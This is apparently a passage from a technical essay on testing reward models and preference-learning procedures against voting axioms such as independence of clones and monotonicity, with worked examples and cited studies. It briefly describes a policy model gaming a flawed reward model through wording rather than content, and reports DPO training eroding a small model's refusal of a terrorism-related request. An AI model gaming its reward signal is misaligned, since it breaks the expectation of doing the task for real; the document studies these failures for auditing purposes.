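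Matone and colleagues then continued training with the participation loss added. On 1,056 new profiles, the participation loss of all eight networks rounded to zero, and the Copeland network's average error rose only to 0.005. Even if none of those profiles contained a violation, the violation rate could still be 0.28%. With at least four candidates and 12 voters, no rule that elects a single winner can satisfy both participation and the Condorcet principle, so any method of picking one winner from the Copeland network's lotteries must violate one of the two axioms on some profile.

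Hornischer and Terzopoulou leave monotonicity to future work, and Caiata and colleagues leave independence of clones. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (2025) includes a sampled monotonicity test, but applies it to a method for choosing between voting rules, not to a neural network. The test moves the top alternative up on the ballots of a random 20% to 80% of voters and checks whether it stays on top. With ten or more alternatives, violations occurred in fewer than 5% of tests under all but one distribution. A single ballot rarely affects the result, and changing many at once avoids this problem.

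### Why reward models are harder to test

Testing a voting network for neutrality on 400 profiles, with 50 renamings each, requires computing 20,400 outputs. Hornischer and Terzopoulou ran all their experiments on a laptop without a graphics processor. In reward learning, each output would require its own training run. The participation test of Matone and colleagues would require 47,520 runs. Even with only one renaming per profile, the neutrality test would require 800 runs.

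The measured violation rates don't carry over to reward models either. A voting network learns to imitate a rule from examples, and it violates neutrality when it imitates the rule better under some candidate names than others. A reward model isn't trained to imitate a rule, and its violations are more likely to come from the content of the responses. Anonymity is easier to compare, because the standard loss doesn't depend on who made each comparison, much as the word-embedding classifier's average doesn't depend on the order of the ballots.

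The counting argument applies to reward models because it does not depend on how a rule produces its results. In the earlier example, an auditor gets the Borda winner on all of 300 random datasets, which limits the error to 1%. If datasets are drawn uniformly at random, a neutrality test with 50 renamings per dataset could still fail on up to 51% of datasets, while a test with one renaming could fail on at most 2%. When each renaming requires a training run, the auditor will usually do better to test new datasets with one renaming each.

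## Independence of clones: scoring tests and retraining tests

Suppose ten annotators rank three answers to a question. Six rank them B, C, A, three rank them C, A, B, and one ranks them A, B, C. B beats C by seven votes to three and A by six to four, so B is the Condorcet winner. B also has the highest average win rate, so idealised Bradley-Terry training gives it the highest score. If we add a duplicate of A that every annotator ranks level with A, C gets the highest score instead, even though the annotators still rank A, B and C as before.

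| Response | Average win rate | Fitted score | Average win rate with the duplicate | Fitted score with the duplicate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.65 | 1.17 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| C | 0.60 | 1.03 | 0.70 | 1.22 |
| A | 0.25 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Duplicate of A | – | – | 0.33 | 0 |

C beats A by nine votes to one, while B beats A only by six to four. With the duplicate of A in the data, both results count twice, and C gains more from this than B. The new scores imply that 44% of annotators prefer B to C, when 70% actually do.

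The duplicate matters only because no set of scores reproduces these votes. In the Bradley-Terry model, odds multiply, so odds of 7 to 3 for B over C and 9 to 1 for C over A imply odds of 21 to 1 for B over A, but the annotators split six to four on that pair. The trained scores are a compromise between the three pairs, and the duplicate shifts that compromise towards the pairs that involve A. If some set of scores reproduced every vote share exactly, it would minimise the loss on each pair separately, and counting some pairs twice would not change those scores. An auditor looking for clone violations should therefore start with prompts on which the annotators' disagreements don't fit the Bradley-Terry model.

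### What robustness to clones requires

Tideman's definition of clones relies on full rankings, which annotators rarely give, so Procaccia and colleagues define clones by their features. Each response has a list of numbers that describes it, such as an embedding, which a language model computes to represent the meaning of a text. Two responses are approximate clones if their lists are close together. Procaccia and colleagues also assume that the values an annotator gives to two responses differ by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between their lists.

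A training procedure is *robust to approximate clones* if, for every set of responses and every tolerance δ > 0, there is a distance ε > 0 such that two things hold whenever someone adds a response x′ within ε of an existing response x:

- The new model's scores for x and x′ differ by at most δ.
- The score of every original response changes by at most δ.

Both conditions apply only to representative datasets, in which the recorded preference share on each pair equals the true share in the population. With fewer comparisons, adding a near-copy provides new evidence about what people like, so the scores should change.

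The classical axiom requires only that the winner stay the same, whereas this definition limits changes to every score. It is also more lenient, because it allows small changes. Delemazure proved that some leniency is unavoidable. If a rule follows the majority when there are two candidates, it cannot guarantee that removing either of two near-clones never affects the result, however few voters rank another candidate between them. In the proof, a single vote decides every head-to-head contest, so the Borda scores are almost tied and a tiny change in them can change the winner.

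Standard training, with the Bradley-Terry loss and a small penalty on large scores, is not robust to approximate clones. Procaccia and colleagues prove this with an example much like the one above. In their example, 40% of annotators rank the responses a > b > c, 30% rank them c > a > b, and 30% rank them b > c > a. Their choices are noisy, so 64% of comparisons favour a over b, 64% favour b over c, and 55% favour c over a. Response a has the highest average win rate, but b has the highest after c is duplicated. Because the majorities form a cycle, one could argue that none of the three responses has a strong claim to win. That argument doesn't apply to the example with ten annotators, where B beats every rival.

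Training on majority choices instead of the votes would keep B first, since B wins all its contests with or without the duplicate. In other cases, a duplicate can still change the winner. In the cycle of a, b and c, each response wins one contest, so the Copeland rule returns a three-way tie. Duplicating c gives b a second win, which makes b the sole winner.

### Giving near-copies less weight

A developer can handle exact duplicates by merging the records of identical responses before training, but this misses copies that differ by even one word. Procaccia and colleagues instead change the loss, multiplying each comparison's term by the weights of the two responses in it. A response's weight is the share of the space of all possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other response in the data.

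They illustrate this with responses represented as points in a square. Responses at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third response at (0.9, 1) gives the two copies a combined weight of 0.42, and the other weights fall to 0.34 and 0.24. Adding a near-copy therefore mostly splits the weight of the response it resembles and reduces the other weights only slightly.

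For the ten annotators, splitting A's weight equally between A and its duplicate restores the original averages. Each comparison with either copy counts half, so B's average is (0.7 + 0.3 + 0.3)/2 = 0.65 and C's is (0.3 + 0.45 + 0.45)/2 = 0.60.

The proof that weighted training is robust changes the old loss into the new one in three steps. It first replaces the old weights with the new ones, counting the weight of both copies towards x. It then splits x into x and x′ with identical win rates, which leaves every score unchanged. Finally, it gives x′ its true win rates, which are close to those of x because annotators value similar responses similarly. The first and third steps each change the scores by at most a constant multiple of √ε, so halving this bound requires the near-copy to be four times as close.

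Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025) criticise these weights in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*. They study how to combine many tests of AI systems into one benchmark when some of the tests overlap, which raises the same question of how to share weight among near-copies. They object that near-copies can get very unequal weights. In the square, the new point gets 0.395 and the point it copies gets 0.025. They also object that the weights jump when near-copies become exact copies, and that all the weights depend on which space of possible responses the developer chooses.

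The unequal split does no harm in the theorem, which assumes the recorded shares are exact. It could do harm with real data, because most of the weight might fall on a response with only a few noisy comparisons, or on one that somebody added on purpose. No alternative is perfect. Berriaud and Wattenhofer show that some pairs of near-copies must get clearly different weights if the weighting treats symmetrical points alike and if replacing a point with a group of near-copies barely changes the total weight there. They keep the weights of near-copies equal and accept that weight may move between neighbouring responses.

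### The Paris experiment

Procaccia and colleagues also tried both kinds of training on the request "Describe Paris". GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, wrote the descriptions and simulated the annotators. Of these annotators, 40% really liked romance, were mildly interested in art and had no interest in food. Another 30% preferred food, then romance, then art, and the last 30% preferred art, then food, then romance.

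The experiment used two datasets of 1,000 comparisons each. For each comparison in the first dataset, the model wrote descriptions of two topics drawn at random from food, art and romance, and a random annotator chose between them. The second dataset added "restaurants" to the topics, as a near-copy of food. Small neural networks were then trained on the embeddings of the descriptions, and the scores were averaged over 20 runs.

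With standard training, descriptions about romance had the highest average score in the first dataset and descriptions about art had the highest in the second. With weighted training, the averages for the three topics were about the same in both datasets, and romance had the highest in each. Romance also stayed highest when the weights were computed over a different space of possible responses.

The change is in the direction the theory predicts, since 70% of these annotators prefer art to food and only 40% prefer romance to food. Its size is less certain. If every annotator followed their stated tastes exactly, romance would go from 5 points ahead of art in average win rate to about 7 points behind, a swing of 12 points. But each pair of different topics has only about 220 comparisons in the first dataset and 125 in the second, so random sampling alone would give the swing a standard error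 of between 5 and 6 points. Averaging over 20 training runs doesn't reduce this error unless each run used fresh data. Procaccia and colleagues consider the datasets large enough that chance cannot be the whole explanation. That is reasonable for a swing of about two standard errors, but repeating the experiment with several pairs of datasets would settle the question.

They acknowledge the other limits. They built the experiment's single case to show the problem, so it doesn't indicate how often clones cause trouble in practice. Ordinary answers to "Describe Paris" would probably mix the topics, and with other annotators the extra restaurants might have made no difference. The theory also assumes many comparisons of every pair, whereas each description in the experiment appeared in only one comparison. They suggest grouping similar responses and treating each group as a single alternative,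 though the groups could still resemble one another.

### Scoring near-copies with a trained model

An auditor can check the first condition in the definition by scoring a response and its near-copy with one trained model. Checking the second condition requires retraining the model.

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, ran the largest set of tests relevant to the first condition. They took RewardBench, a standard collection of prompts, each with a better and a worse response, and altered the texts in 28 ways that should not change which response is better. They then measured how often ten leading public reward models of December 2024 still scored the better response higher. The table gives some results for one of these models, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2.

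| Change to the texts | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Spaces around punctuation marks | 92% | 91% |
| One word deleted from each text | 91% | 89% |
| Neighbouring letters swapped in half of the words | 91% | 84% |
| Paraphrase by a language model | 91% | 75% |
| Final answers to maths problems in each other's format | 95% | 73% |
| Letters replaced with look-alikes from other alphabets | 90% | 59% |

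In RewardBench's maths problems, every correct solution puts its final answer in a box and every incorrect one puts it under a heading. The reward model seems to have learned to prefer the box, which would explain the maths result. The look-alike letters are the purest case of a clone for human readers, who cannot see any difference. But the model receives different characters, and its accuracy falls most of the way to the 50% expected from random guessing.

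These figures understate how often the order of a pair changes, because changes from wrong to right offset some of the changes from right to wrong. If paraphrasing makes 20% of right answers wrong and 4% of wrong answers right, accuracy falls by less than 20 points. The figures also don't measure the difference between a response's score and its copy's score, which the definition is based on. Wu and colleagues found that some alterations changed the scores drastically while leaving accuracy about the same. An auditor should score each response and its copy and compare the typical gap with the gap between two unrelated responses to the same prompt.

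Some of the gap may be justified. Wu and colleagues checked a few paraphrases by hand and do not guarantee that the rest kept their meaning. A typo makes a response slightly worse, so a slightly lower score is fair. They therefore altered both responses in each pair, reasoning that the damage should affect both equally.

They also trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores, by adding to the loss a multiple of

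(r(y) − r(paraphrase of y))²

On ordinary chat prompts, the average loss of accuracy over all alterations fell from 15.3 to 7.9 points, and the loss from paraphrasing alone fell from 5.0 to 1.4. On maths and coding prompts, the loss from paraphrasing rose slightly, from 4.9 to 5.5 points. The training also lowered accuracy on unaltered prompts, from 93.6% to 90.5% for ordinary chat. Even so, when each reward model picked the best of 64 responses, an AI judge usually preferred the new model's picks.

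*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) reused the benchmark to compare standard reward models with two kinds trained for robustness, built on the Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5 language models. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) applied the idea to models that judge a recorded attempt at a task against a written instruction, rewording the instruction while keeping the attempt the same. Many general-purpose models changed their verdicts, while models trained specifically to give rewards were much more consistent. Because these tests reword the prompt, they provide little evidence about clones among the responses. But the paper's point that a model can be consistent across paraphrases and still be systematically wrong applies to both reworded prompts and cloned responses.

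### Why a perfect score is not enough

A reward model can pass every scoring test and still come from a procedure that violates independence of clones. A model without random elements always gives identical texts identical scores. In the ten-annotator example, A and its duplicate therefore get the same score, which meets the first condition, but adding the duplicate reverses the order of B and C. The harm is in the scores of the other responses, which look normal unless the auditor knows what they would have been without the duplicate.

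A model can also pass because its scores depend too little on what a response says. One that gave every response the same score would pass every test of the first condition. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, found a milder version of this problem. They collected pairs of similar instructions that need different answers, such as asking what RAM or ROM stands for. Given one instruction and both answers, reward models built on the early LLaMA-7B model scored the right answer higher 53.6% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. People picked the right answer 82.8% of the time. A scoring test should therefore include pairs that look alike but deserve different scores, to catch models that pass only because they are insensitive to content.

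Failing a scoring test is a fault in a reward model, because a language model later trained on its scores can raise its reward by finding wording that scores higher, without improving the content. But the failure does not by itself show that the training procedure violates independence of clones. The definition concerns copies in the reward model's training data, and most benchmark texts were not in that data. Failing on unseen paraphrases shows that the model generalises badly from one wording to another. The procedure might still keep the other scores steady when a copy is added to the data.

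### Designing a retraining test

Testing the second condition requires two groups of training runs, one on data with the near-copies and a control group on data without them.

1. Choose a response x to copy and two other responses to the same prompt, B and C, whose scores the test will follow.
2. Write near-copies of x, and record the same results for them against the same opponents as for x.
3. Train k models on the data with the near-copies and k models on the control data.
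4. Compare B's average lead over C in the two groups.

The test follows a lead and not a single score because only score differences matter to the Bradley-Terry loss.

Copying the labels in step 2 makes the near-copy a true clone in the votes. If annotators judged the near-copies afresh, chance would give the copies slightly different win rates, and this new information might shift the scores. The control group also needs extra data, or the test will confuse the effect of clones with the effect of more training. Repeating comparisons drawn at random from the whole dataset makes the two datasets the same size without favouring any kind of response.

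Adding one near-copy to a dataset of 100,000 comparisons will almost certainly have no measurable effect. A more realistic test copies a whole kind of response, as in the Paris experiment, where restaurant descriptions raised the share of texts about food from a third to a half. The auditor can run the test with near-copies making up 1%, 5% and 20% of the comparisons for a prompt and report the shift for each.

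To save runs, the auditor can first calculate the average win rates with and without the copies, then test only the cases where B and C should change places. Cases chosen this way can prove a violation, but estimating how common violations are requires a random sample. Delemazure gives an idea of how often the Borda rule itself fails, using votes by groups of five people on four AI-written statements of the group's opinion. Two statements were perfect clones in 36.5% of the groups, about twice as often as in random rankings. Removing one of two perfect clones left the Borda result unchanged for 91% of pairs, compared with 71% for pairs that one of the five voters had separated. The corresponding figures for instant-runoff voting were 100% and 85%. At a failure rate of 9%, an auditor would need 32 random cases for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

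### How many training runs

Let σ be the standard deviation of B's lead over C between training runs that use the same data but different random seeds. The average over k runs has a standard error of σ/√k, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of σ√(2/k). A two-sided test at the 5% level detects a difference of more than 1.96 standard errors. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the true shift must exceed this threshold by a further 0.84 standard errors. The smallest shift that the test can reliably detect is therefore about

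2.8σ√(2/k)

An auditor with only a few runs must also estimate σ from them, which raises the figure. The table assumes a σ of 0.2.

| Runs per group | Smallest detectable shift, σ known | Smallest detectable shift, σ estimated |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 50 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

In the ten-annotator example, the lead moves by about 0.37, from 0.14 in B's favour to 0.23 in C's. Detecting that shift takes six runs per group, or 12 in total. Detecting a shift half as large takes four times as many runs, so small effects soon become impractical to detect in a large model.

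Pairing the runs can help. The auditor uses the same seed for one run in each group and looks at the difference within each pair. If ρ is the correlation between the leads in paired runs, the detectable shift falls to

2.8σ√(2(1 − ρ)/k)

With ρ at 0.5, half as many runs are enough. The two runs will stay similar only if they also process the shared comparisons in the same order, so the copied comparisons should occupy the same positions in one run as the control group's repeats do in the other. Even then, small differences can grow during training until the runs have little in common, so the auditor should estimate ρ from the first few pairs rather than assume that fewer runs will be enough.

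A statistically insignificant result does not mean that the procedure has passed. With three runs per group and a σ of 0.2, the test would usually miss a shift as large as the one in the example. To conclude that copies do no harm, the auditor has to choose a tolerance δ in advance and show that the whole confidence interval for the shift lies between −δ and δ. If the true shift is zero and the auditor uses a 90% interval, δ must be at least 2.9σ√(2/k) to give an 80% chance of showing this. That is about the same as the smallest detectable shift.

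More seeds give a more precise answer about one dataset and one set of copies, but they don't show whether other datasets would give the same answer. An auditor who wants to make a claim about the annotator population should draw a new sample of comparisons for each run, which adds sampling variation to σ. Estimating a violation rate also requires many cases. At 12 runs each, the 32 cases above would take 384 training runs.

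A design that needs fewer training runs puts many cases into each run. Suppose the auditor has 200 prompts with near-copies ready. In each pair of runs, a random half of the prompts get their copies in the first run and the other half get theirs in the second, so every prompt serves as its own control. For each prompt, the auditor predicts from the average win rates whether the copies should help B or C, then averages the shifts in the predicted direction over all the prompts. This can reveal a small effect that no single prompt would show. But copies for one prompt can change the scores for another, because all the scores come from the same weights. If the effect spreads to the control prompts, the measured shift will be too small.

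### How similar is similar enough

The definition doesn't fix how close two responses must be to count as clones. It requires only that, for any tolerance, some distance is close enough. Testing near-copies at one distance therefore can't show that a procedure violates the definition, because the procedure might behave well with closer copies. An exact duplicate lies within every distance, so if adding one changes the other responses' scores by a given amount when the labels match the population's preferences, the procedure is not robust for any smaller tolerance.

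A developer who merges identical responses will pass that test automatically, so the auditor should repeat it with copies at several distances, such as cosine similarities of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.9. Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction, and it equals 1 when their directions are identical. As the copies get closer, the shift in the other scores should shrink towards zero under a robust procedure, but in the ten-annotator example it would approach 0.37.

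Similar embeddings are not enough to identify a clone. Shen and colleagues collected pairs of instructions, such as the questions about RAM and ROM, that had similarities between 0.75 and 0.9 but needed different answers. A higher threshold would exclude most such pairs but perhaps not all. "Take 5 mg" and "take 50 mg" differ by one character, and an annotator who knows the drug may value one highly and consider the other dangerous. The assumption that people value similar responses similarly then holds only with a huge multiple, which makes the guarantee for weighted training almost useless.

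An auditor can check the copies against people's judgments. Annotators who compare a response with its near-copy should split about evenly, and the two should do about equally well against other responses. Estimating the split on one pair to within five percentage points takes about 384 judgments, which is practical for a few important pairs. For the rest, the auditor might check a random sample of pairs with fewer judgments each and discard any method of writing copies that often produces an uneven split.

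### Who decides what counts as a clone

Voters' rankings determine which responses are clones under Tideman's definition, whereas under Procaccia and colleagues' definition it depends on the chosen features and distance measure. The same pair can therefore be clones under one definition and not the other. In the earlier five-annotator election, B and its clumsier version C were clones in Tideman's sense, but all five annotators preferred B. Procaccia and colleagues' assumptions imply that people should be nearly indifferent between close copies, so B and C cannot be close.

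The difference affects the result. Suppose a developer nevertheless treats B and C as copies, giving them weights of one quarter each and A a weight of one half. Counting a response against itself as half a win, B's weighted average win rate is 0.575 and A's is 0.55, so B wins. Without C, A wins by 0.55 to 0.45. Weighted training is therefore robust to clones as Procaccia and colleagues define them but can still violate Tideman's axiom, because B's unanimous victory over C still raises B's average win rate.

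Whoever chooses the distance measure also decides whose comparisons count for less, because training gives less weight to comparisons involving answers that the measure groups together. Suppose a religious minority favours a group of answers that have similar general-purpose embeddings but differ in ways that matter to believers. The answers would be treated as copies, and training would give less weight to the differences between them. The measure can also fail to group real copies. A translated answer may get an embedding far from the original's, so anyone who wanted to give an answer extra weight could add it in several languages.

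Berriaud and Wattenhofer assume that practitioners will supply a suitable distance measure, and leave the choice outside the scope of their work. In an audit, the auditor should fix the measure and the threshold before training starts, because a developer who picks the measure after seeing the results could declare any troublesome copies too far apart to count as clones. The measure should preferably use a different embedding from the one the developer uses to compute the weights. If the developer and the auditor disagree about whether two answers are the same, the annotators' own judgments seem the best way to settle it, since the axiom exists to protect their preferences.

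## Monotonicity: what happens when a preference is added

When an annotator adds a preference for response y over response z, retraining the reward model can lower y's score instead of raising it, even if everything works as intended.

Training a linear reward model on a preference for response y over response z can lower y's score. If y has features (1, 0) and z has features (2, 1), the quickest way to widen y's lead over z is to move the weights in the direction of y's features minus z's, which is (−1, −1). One step of exactly that size widens the lead by 2, but it does so by lowering y's score by 1 and z's by 3.

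Full retraining can do more damage. Suppose a third response, u, has features (0, 0), so its score is always 0. The data contain three comparisons in which y beats u and one in which u beats z, and the loss includes a penalty of half the squared length of the weights. The table shows the scores at the minimum of the loss, first with these data and then with extra comparisons in which y beats z. The last column is the probability that a language model would write y if it chose among only these three responses, each with probability proportional to e^score.

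| Extra labels for y over z | Score of y | Score of z | Score of u | Lead of y over z | Probability of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.24 | 39% |
| 1 | 0.19 | −0.39 | 0 | 0.58 | 42% |
| 10 | −0.14 | −1.89 | 0 | 1.75 | 43% |

After ten extra labels in its favour, y drops from first place, which violates the voting axiom. Yet y's lead over z grows sevenfold, and y's probability rises because z loses most of its probability. If there were ten responses like u instead of one, however, y's probability would fall from 11% to 8%.

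### Which quantity has to rise

*On Monotonicity in AI Alignment* (Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes several kinds of monotonicity in methods that learn from comparisons. The table lists four of them and adds the voting axiom.

| Version | Requirement when the data favour y over z more strongly |
|---|---|
| Pairwise | The lead of y over z does not shrink |
| Individual score | The score of y does not fall, and the score of z does not rise |
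| Individual probability | The language model does not become less likely to write y or more likely to write z |
| Fully pairwise | The lead of y over every other response does not shrink |
| Winner | If y ranked first, it still does |

Ge and colleagues define the winner version for linear rewards. They prove that their rule, which they designed to satisfy unanimity and pairwise majority consistency, also satisfies this axiom. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) uses a probability version, in which moving a response up in some voters' rankings must not make the final language model less likely to write it.

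Each version can hold for a tiny change in the data or for a change of any size, and at the minimum of the loss or after a single gradient step. That makes twenty different claims, and an audit has to name the one it tested. The fully pairwise version is the strongest of the three that concern a response's standing among its rivals. If y's lead over every other response grows, y keeps first place, and its probability rises because that probability equals

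1 / (1 + sum over the others w of e^(−(r(y) − r(w))))

The pairwise version alone implies neither, as the example shows.

A reward model's individual scores are the hardest quantity to interpret because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, the loss supervises only score differences. An equal fall in every score is harmless, but the fall in y's score matters in the example because u's score stays at 0. An auditor should therefore track y's lead over a few fixed reference responses along with its raw score.

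Whether y should have lost to u is debatable. Suppose the first feature measures flattery and the second measures length. Annotators who prefer y to the longer and more flattering z may well dislike flattery, which is some reason for a model that generalises from their labels to score u higher, since u contains no flattery. But three direct comparisons favoured y over u and none favoured u. An annotator who wanted y to win would also have done better to say nothing about z, so the procedure gives annotators a reason to withhold honest answers.

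### When every response has its own score

Monotonicity violations come from shared weights. *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia, 2020) studies models in which each alternative has its own free score. It proves that if the best-fitting scores are unique, adding a comparison in which y beats z never shrinks y's lead over any alternative and never improves z's position relative to any alternative. The theorem covers Bradley-Terry and many similar models.

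For three alternatives y, z and u, Noothigattu and colleagues fix y's score at 0. Extra wins for y over z lower z's score. The best score for u, given the other two, rises and falls with z's score, so u's score also falls and y's score rises relative to both. They interpret the result as an incentive to take part, because an annotator's answer can move the scores only in the intended direction.

The other alternatives can still change places. In one simulated dataset, extra wins for b over c swapped the order of a and d. This violates independence of irrelevant alternatives but not monotonicity.

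### Why the gap grows

With shared weights, the pairwise version survives in a weaker form. Bareilles and colleagues proved it for a broad family of methods, including Bradley-Terry training of any network whose scores vary smoothly with its weights. Start at a minimum of the loss and add a comparison "y over z" with a small weight ε. To first order,

change in y's lead over z ≈ ε · (1 − P(y ≻ z)) · gᵀH⁻¹g

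Here g is the gradient of the lead, which lists how fast the lead changes with each weight of the network. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes its curvature.

The formula follows from how the minimum moves. Before the addition, the gradient of the loss is zero. The new comparison adds −ε(1 − P)g to the gradient. Because the old loss has curvature H, the weights shift by ε(1 − P)H⁻¹g to bring the gradient back to zero. Taking the dot product of this shift with g gives the change in the lead.

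Both factors after ε are positive. The predicted probability P is always below 1, so 1 − P is positive. The theorem requires H to be positive definite, meaning that the loss curves upwards in every direction. Its inverse is then positive definite too, so gᵀH⁻¹g is positive for any nonzero g.

The formula for the change in y's own score replaces the first g with the gradient of y's score. The two vectors around H⁻¹ then differ, so the product can be positive or negative. In the example, the formulas predict that one extra label widens the gap by 0.42 and lowers y's score by 0.10. The true changes are 0.34 and 0.09. For ten extra labels, the gap formula predicts 4.2 but the true change is 1.5, so the formula is inaccurate for large changes.

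Some loss functions do not guarantee monotonicity. IPO, for example, uses a squared loss that pulls each reward gap towards a target of 1, so adding another preference for y can shrink a gap that is already wider than 1. If a test detects this shrinkage, the cause is the loss function rather than a fault in training.

*The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to models that learn from both comparisons and individual ratings. It shows that a new graded comparison widens the gap only if its grade exceeds the one the model predicted. If the model predicts that annotators will favour y by 0.6 on a scale from −1 to 1, an answer of 0.4 narrows the gap even though it favours y. A simple win is the highest possible grade, so it always exceeds the prediction. Raising the grade of an existing comparison never narrows the gap.

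Bareilles and colleagues prove monotonicity for changes of any size, provided the loss is convex in the weights and includes a penalty that makes the minimum unique. Their proof adds the new comparisons in small increments. Each increment widens the gap or leaves it unchanged, so the total change can't narrow it. A linear reward model with a penalty on large weights meets these conditions, but a deep network trained as a whole does not. The gap in the first table keeps growing because the model there is linear and has this penalty.

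### Why a response's own score can fall

Individual scores need a much stronger condition. Consider a matrix M with a row and a column for every possible response, in which the entry for y and v measures how far a push on v's score moves y's score at the minimum. A new label pushes y up and z down, so the change in y's score is proportional to

M(y, y) − M(y, z)

The score of y rises if a push on y affects y more than a push on z does. In the example, M(y, y) is 0.39 and M(y, z) is 0.63, so the score of y falls. Bareilles and colleagues prove that individual scores are monotone for small changes if no entry in any row of M is larger than that row's diagonal entry. For a language model, the matrix covers every possible text, and they consider the condition highly unlikely to hold.

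Curvature does not affect the result of a single gradient step. The score of y rises if the squared length of its gradient exceeds the inner product of the gradients of y and z. In a linear model the gradients are the features, so here the squared length is 1, the inner product is 2, and y's score falls by 1.

If a developer trains only the last linear layer and scales every response's internal representation to the same length, a single training step on one comparison cannot lower the preferred response's score. This is because the inner product of two vectors of the same length is never larger than the square of that length. A five-item example in the next paper shows that this guarantee does not extend to full retraining.

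### Models that generalise and stay monotone

In *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models*, Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model can score responses that nobody has compared and still guarantee that a response's own score never falls when the data favour it more, however large the change. A model with a free score for each response is monotone, but it learns nothing about responses outside the comparisons.

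The models here score items by a weighted sum of features and allow graded comparisons. They build on *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons* (2023), which fits a separate score for each item. The loss can include a penalty that pulls the scores of similar items together. With two items whose features differ, monotonicity holds exactly when the inner product of their features is no greater than the squared length of either one. The features (1, 0) and (2, 1) fail because their inner product is 2 and the squared length of (1, 0) is 1.

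For longer lists, the guarantee covers a class of features called diffusion embeddings, named after an analogy with heat. In this analogy, the items are objects that exchange heat with one another and lose some to their surroundings. A comparison acts as a pump that moves heat from the loser to the winner. The winner cannot end up colder, because some of the pumped heat stays with it and the rest only spreads. Features that fit this analogy always give monotone scores.

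The guarantee holds when items are grouped by a single set of categories. For example, if each video on a platform belongs to one channel, its score can be the sum of a channel score and a video-specific score, so a new comparison also affects the scores of other videos on the same channel. With two sets of categories, the guarantee can fail. In one of the paper's examples, items 1, 2 and 3 share a category from one set, and items 3, 4 and 5 share a category from the other. With a certain pattern of earlier comparisons, adding a label that prefers item 2 to item 3 lowers item 2's score. All five items have feature vectors of the same length, so equal lengths do not ensure monotonicity when the model is trained to the minimum of its loss.

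A developer can restore monotonicity for any features and any given pattern of comparisons by giving each item its own free score and shrinking the shared features far enough. However, the more the features shrink, the less the model generalises from a comparison to other items.

Fageot and colleagues also tested how often randomly drawn features satisfy their condition, using 2 to 15 items with 1 to 15 features each. The condition held more often when there were many features per item and much less often when items far outnumbered features. Adding a free score for each item made it hold noticeably more often. Reward models have thousands of features, but the number of possible responses is practically unlimited, so this pattern suggests that few would satisfy the condition over all responses. A reward model is more likely to satisfy it over a short list of candidates. Real representations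 are not random, however, so this is only a rough guide.

In a separate simulation with 25 items and 500 comparisons, a model with both features and free scores was more accurate than a model with either alone. The simulated data came from a model with both parts, which gave the combined model an advantage. With channel-like categories, the combined model needed far fewer comparisons than free scores alone to reach the same accuracy. These experiments show that monotonicity and generalisation are compatible, but none used text or a neural network, so they don't show what a large reward model would lose by guaranteeing both.

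### Falling scores in language models

The evidence from real language models concerns direct preference optimisation (DPO), which applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the language model itself instead of training a separate reward model. A response's implicit reward is a constant times the logarithm of the factor by which training has multiplied its probability.

Bareilles and colleagues used DPO to train base and instruction-tuned Llama models with about 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, six models in all, on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset labeled by AI. At each training step, they compared the scores of the chosen and rejected responses before and after the update. The update sometimes lowered the score of a chosen response or raised the score of a rejected one. This tended to happen less in the base models, though Bareilles and colleagues describe the difference as far from robust.

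They plotted the changes but did not report a violation rate. If each step combined several comparisons, as is usual, other pairs in the batch may have caused some of the falls. The results do not contradict their main theorem, because the experiment measured individual scores after one step and the theorem concerns gaps between scores at a minimum of the loss. They acknowledge that the theorem doesn't explain the results either.

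Other groups had already seen the related problem of falling probabilities, now usually called likelihood displacement. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven reports from 2024 and 2025 that DPO can push the probabilities of both responses towards zero. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) explains that this happens because the loss depends only on the relative margin between the two. Suppose the probability of y falls from 2% to 1% and the probability of z falls from 1% to 0.2%. The ratio rises from 2 to 5, which lowers the loss, but the model now writes y half as often.

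The lost probability can move to harmful responses. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) recounts an earlier experiment with Gemma-2B-it, a small Google model. The model at first refused to explain how a terrorist organisation could infiltrate a government agency, but DPO training shifted probability away from refusals, and the model could then comply. The earlier work linked the problem to pairs whose two responses have similar internal representations, and found that removing those pairs could help more than adding ordinary training on good responses.

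*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes a penalty that keeps the combined probability of each pair roughly constant. In the numerical example, if the total stayed at 3% and the ratio were 5, the probability of y would rise to 2.5% instead of falling.

None of this carries over directly to a separately trained reward model. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared DPO's implicit rewards with explicit ones, which apply a linear layer to the language model's internal representation of the response. Both kinds can be trained from the same starting model with the same data and loss. In their analysis, an update to an explicit reward mainly affects responses with similar representations, while the effect of an update to an implicit reward depends more on the exact words. Raising the implicit reward of one response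 can lower that of a paraphrase. In experiments with six small language models, implicit rewards were less accurate on reworded or translated responses, but did as well or better on mathematics and code. An auditor of an explicit reward model therefore has to measure its monotonicity separately. The one-step condition is easy to check if only the last layer is trained.

### What is left to test

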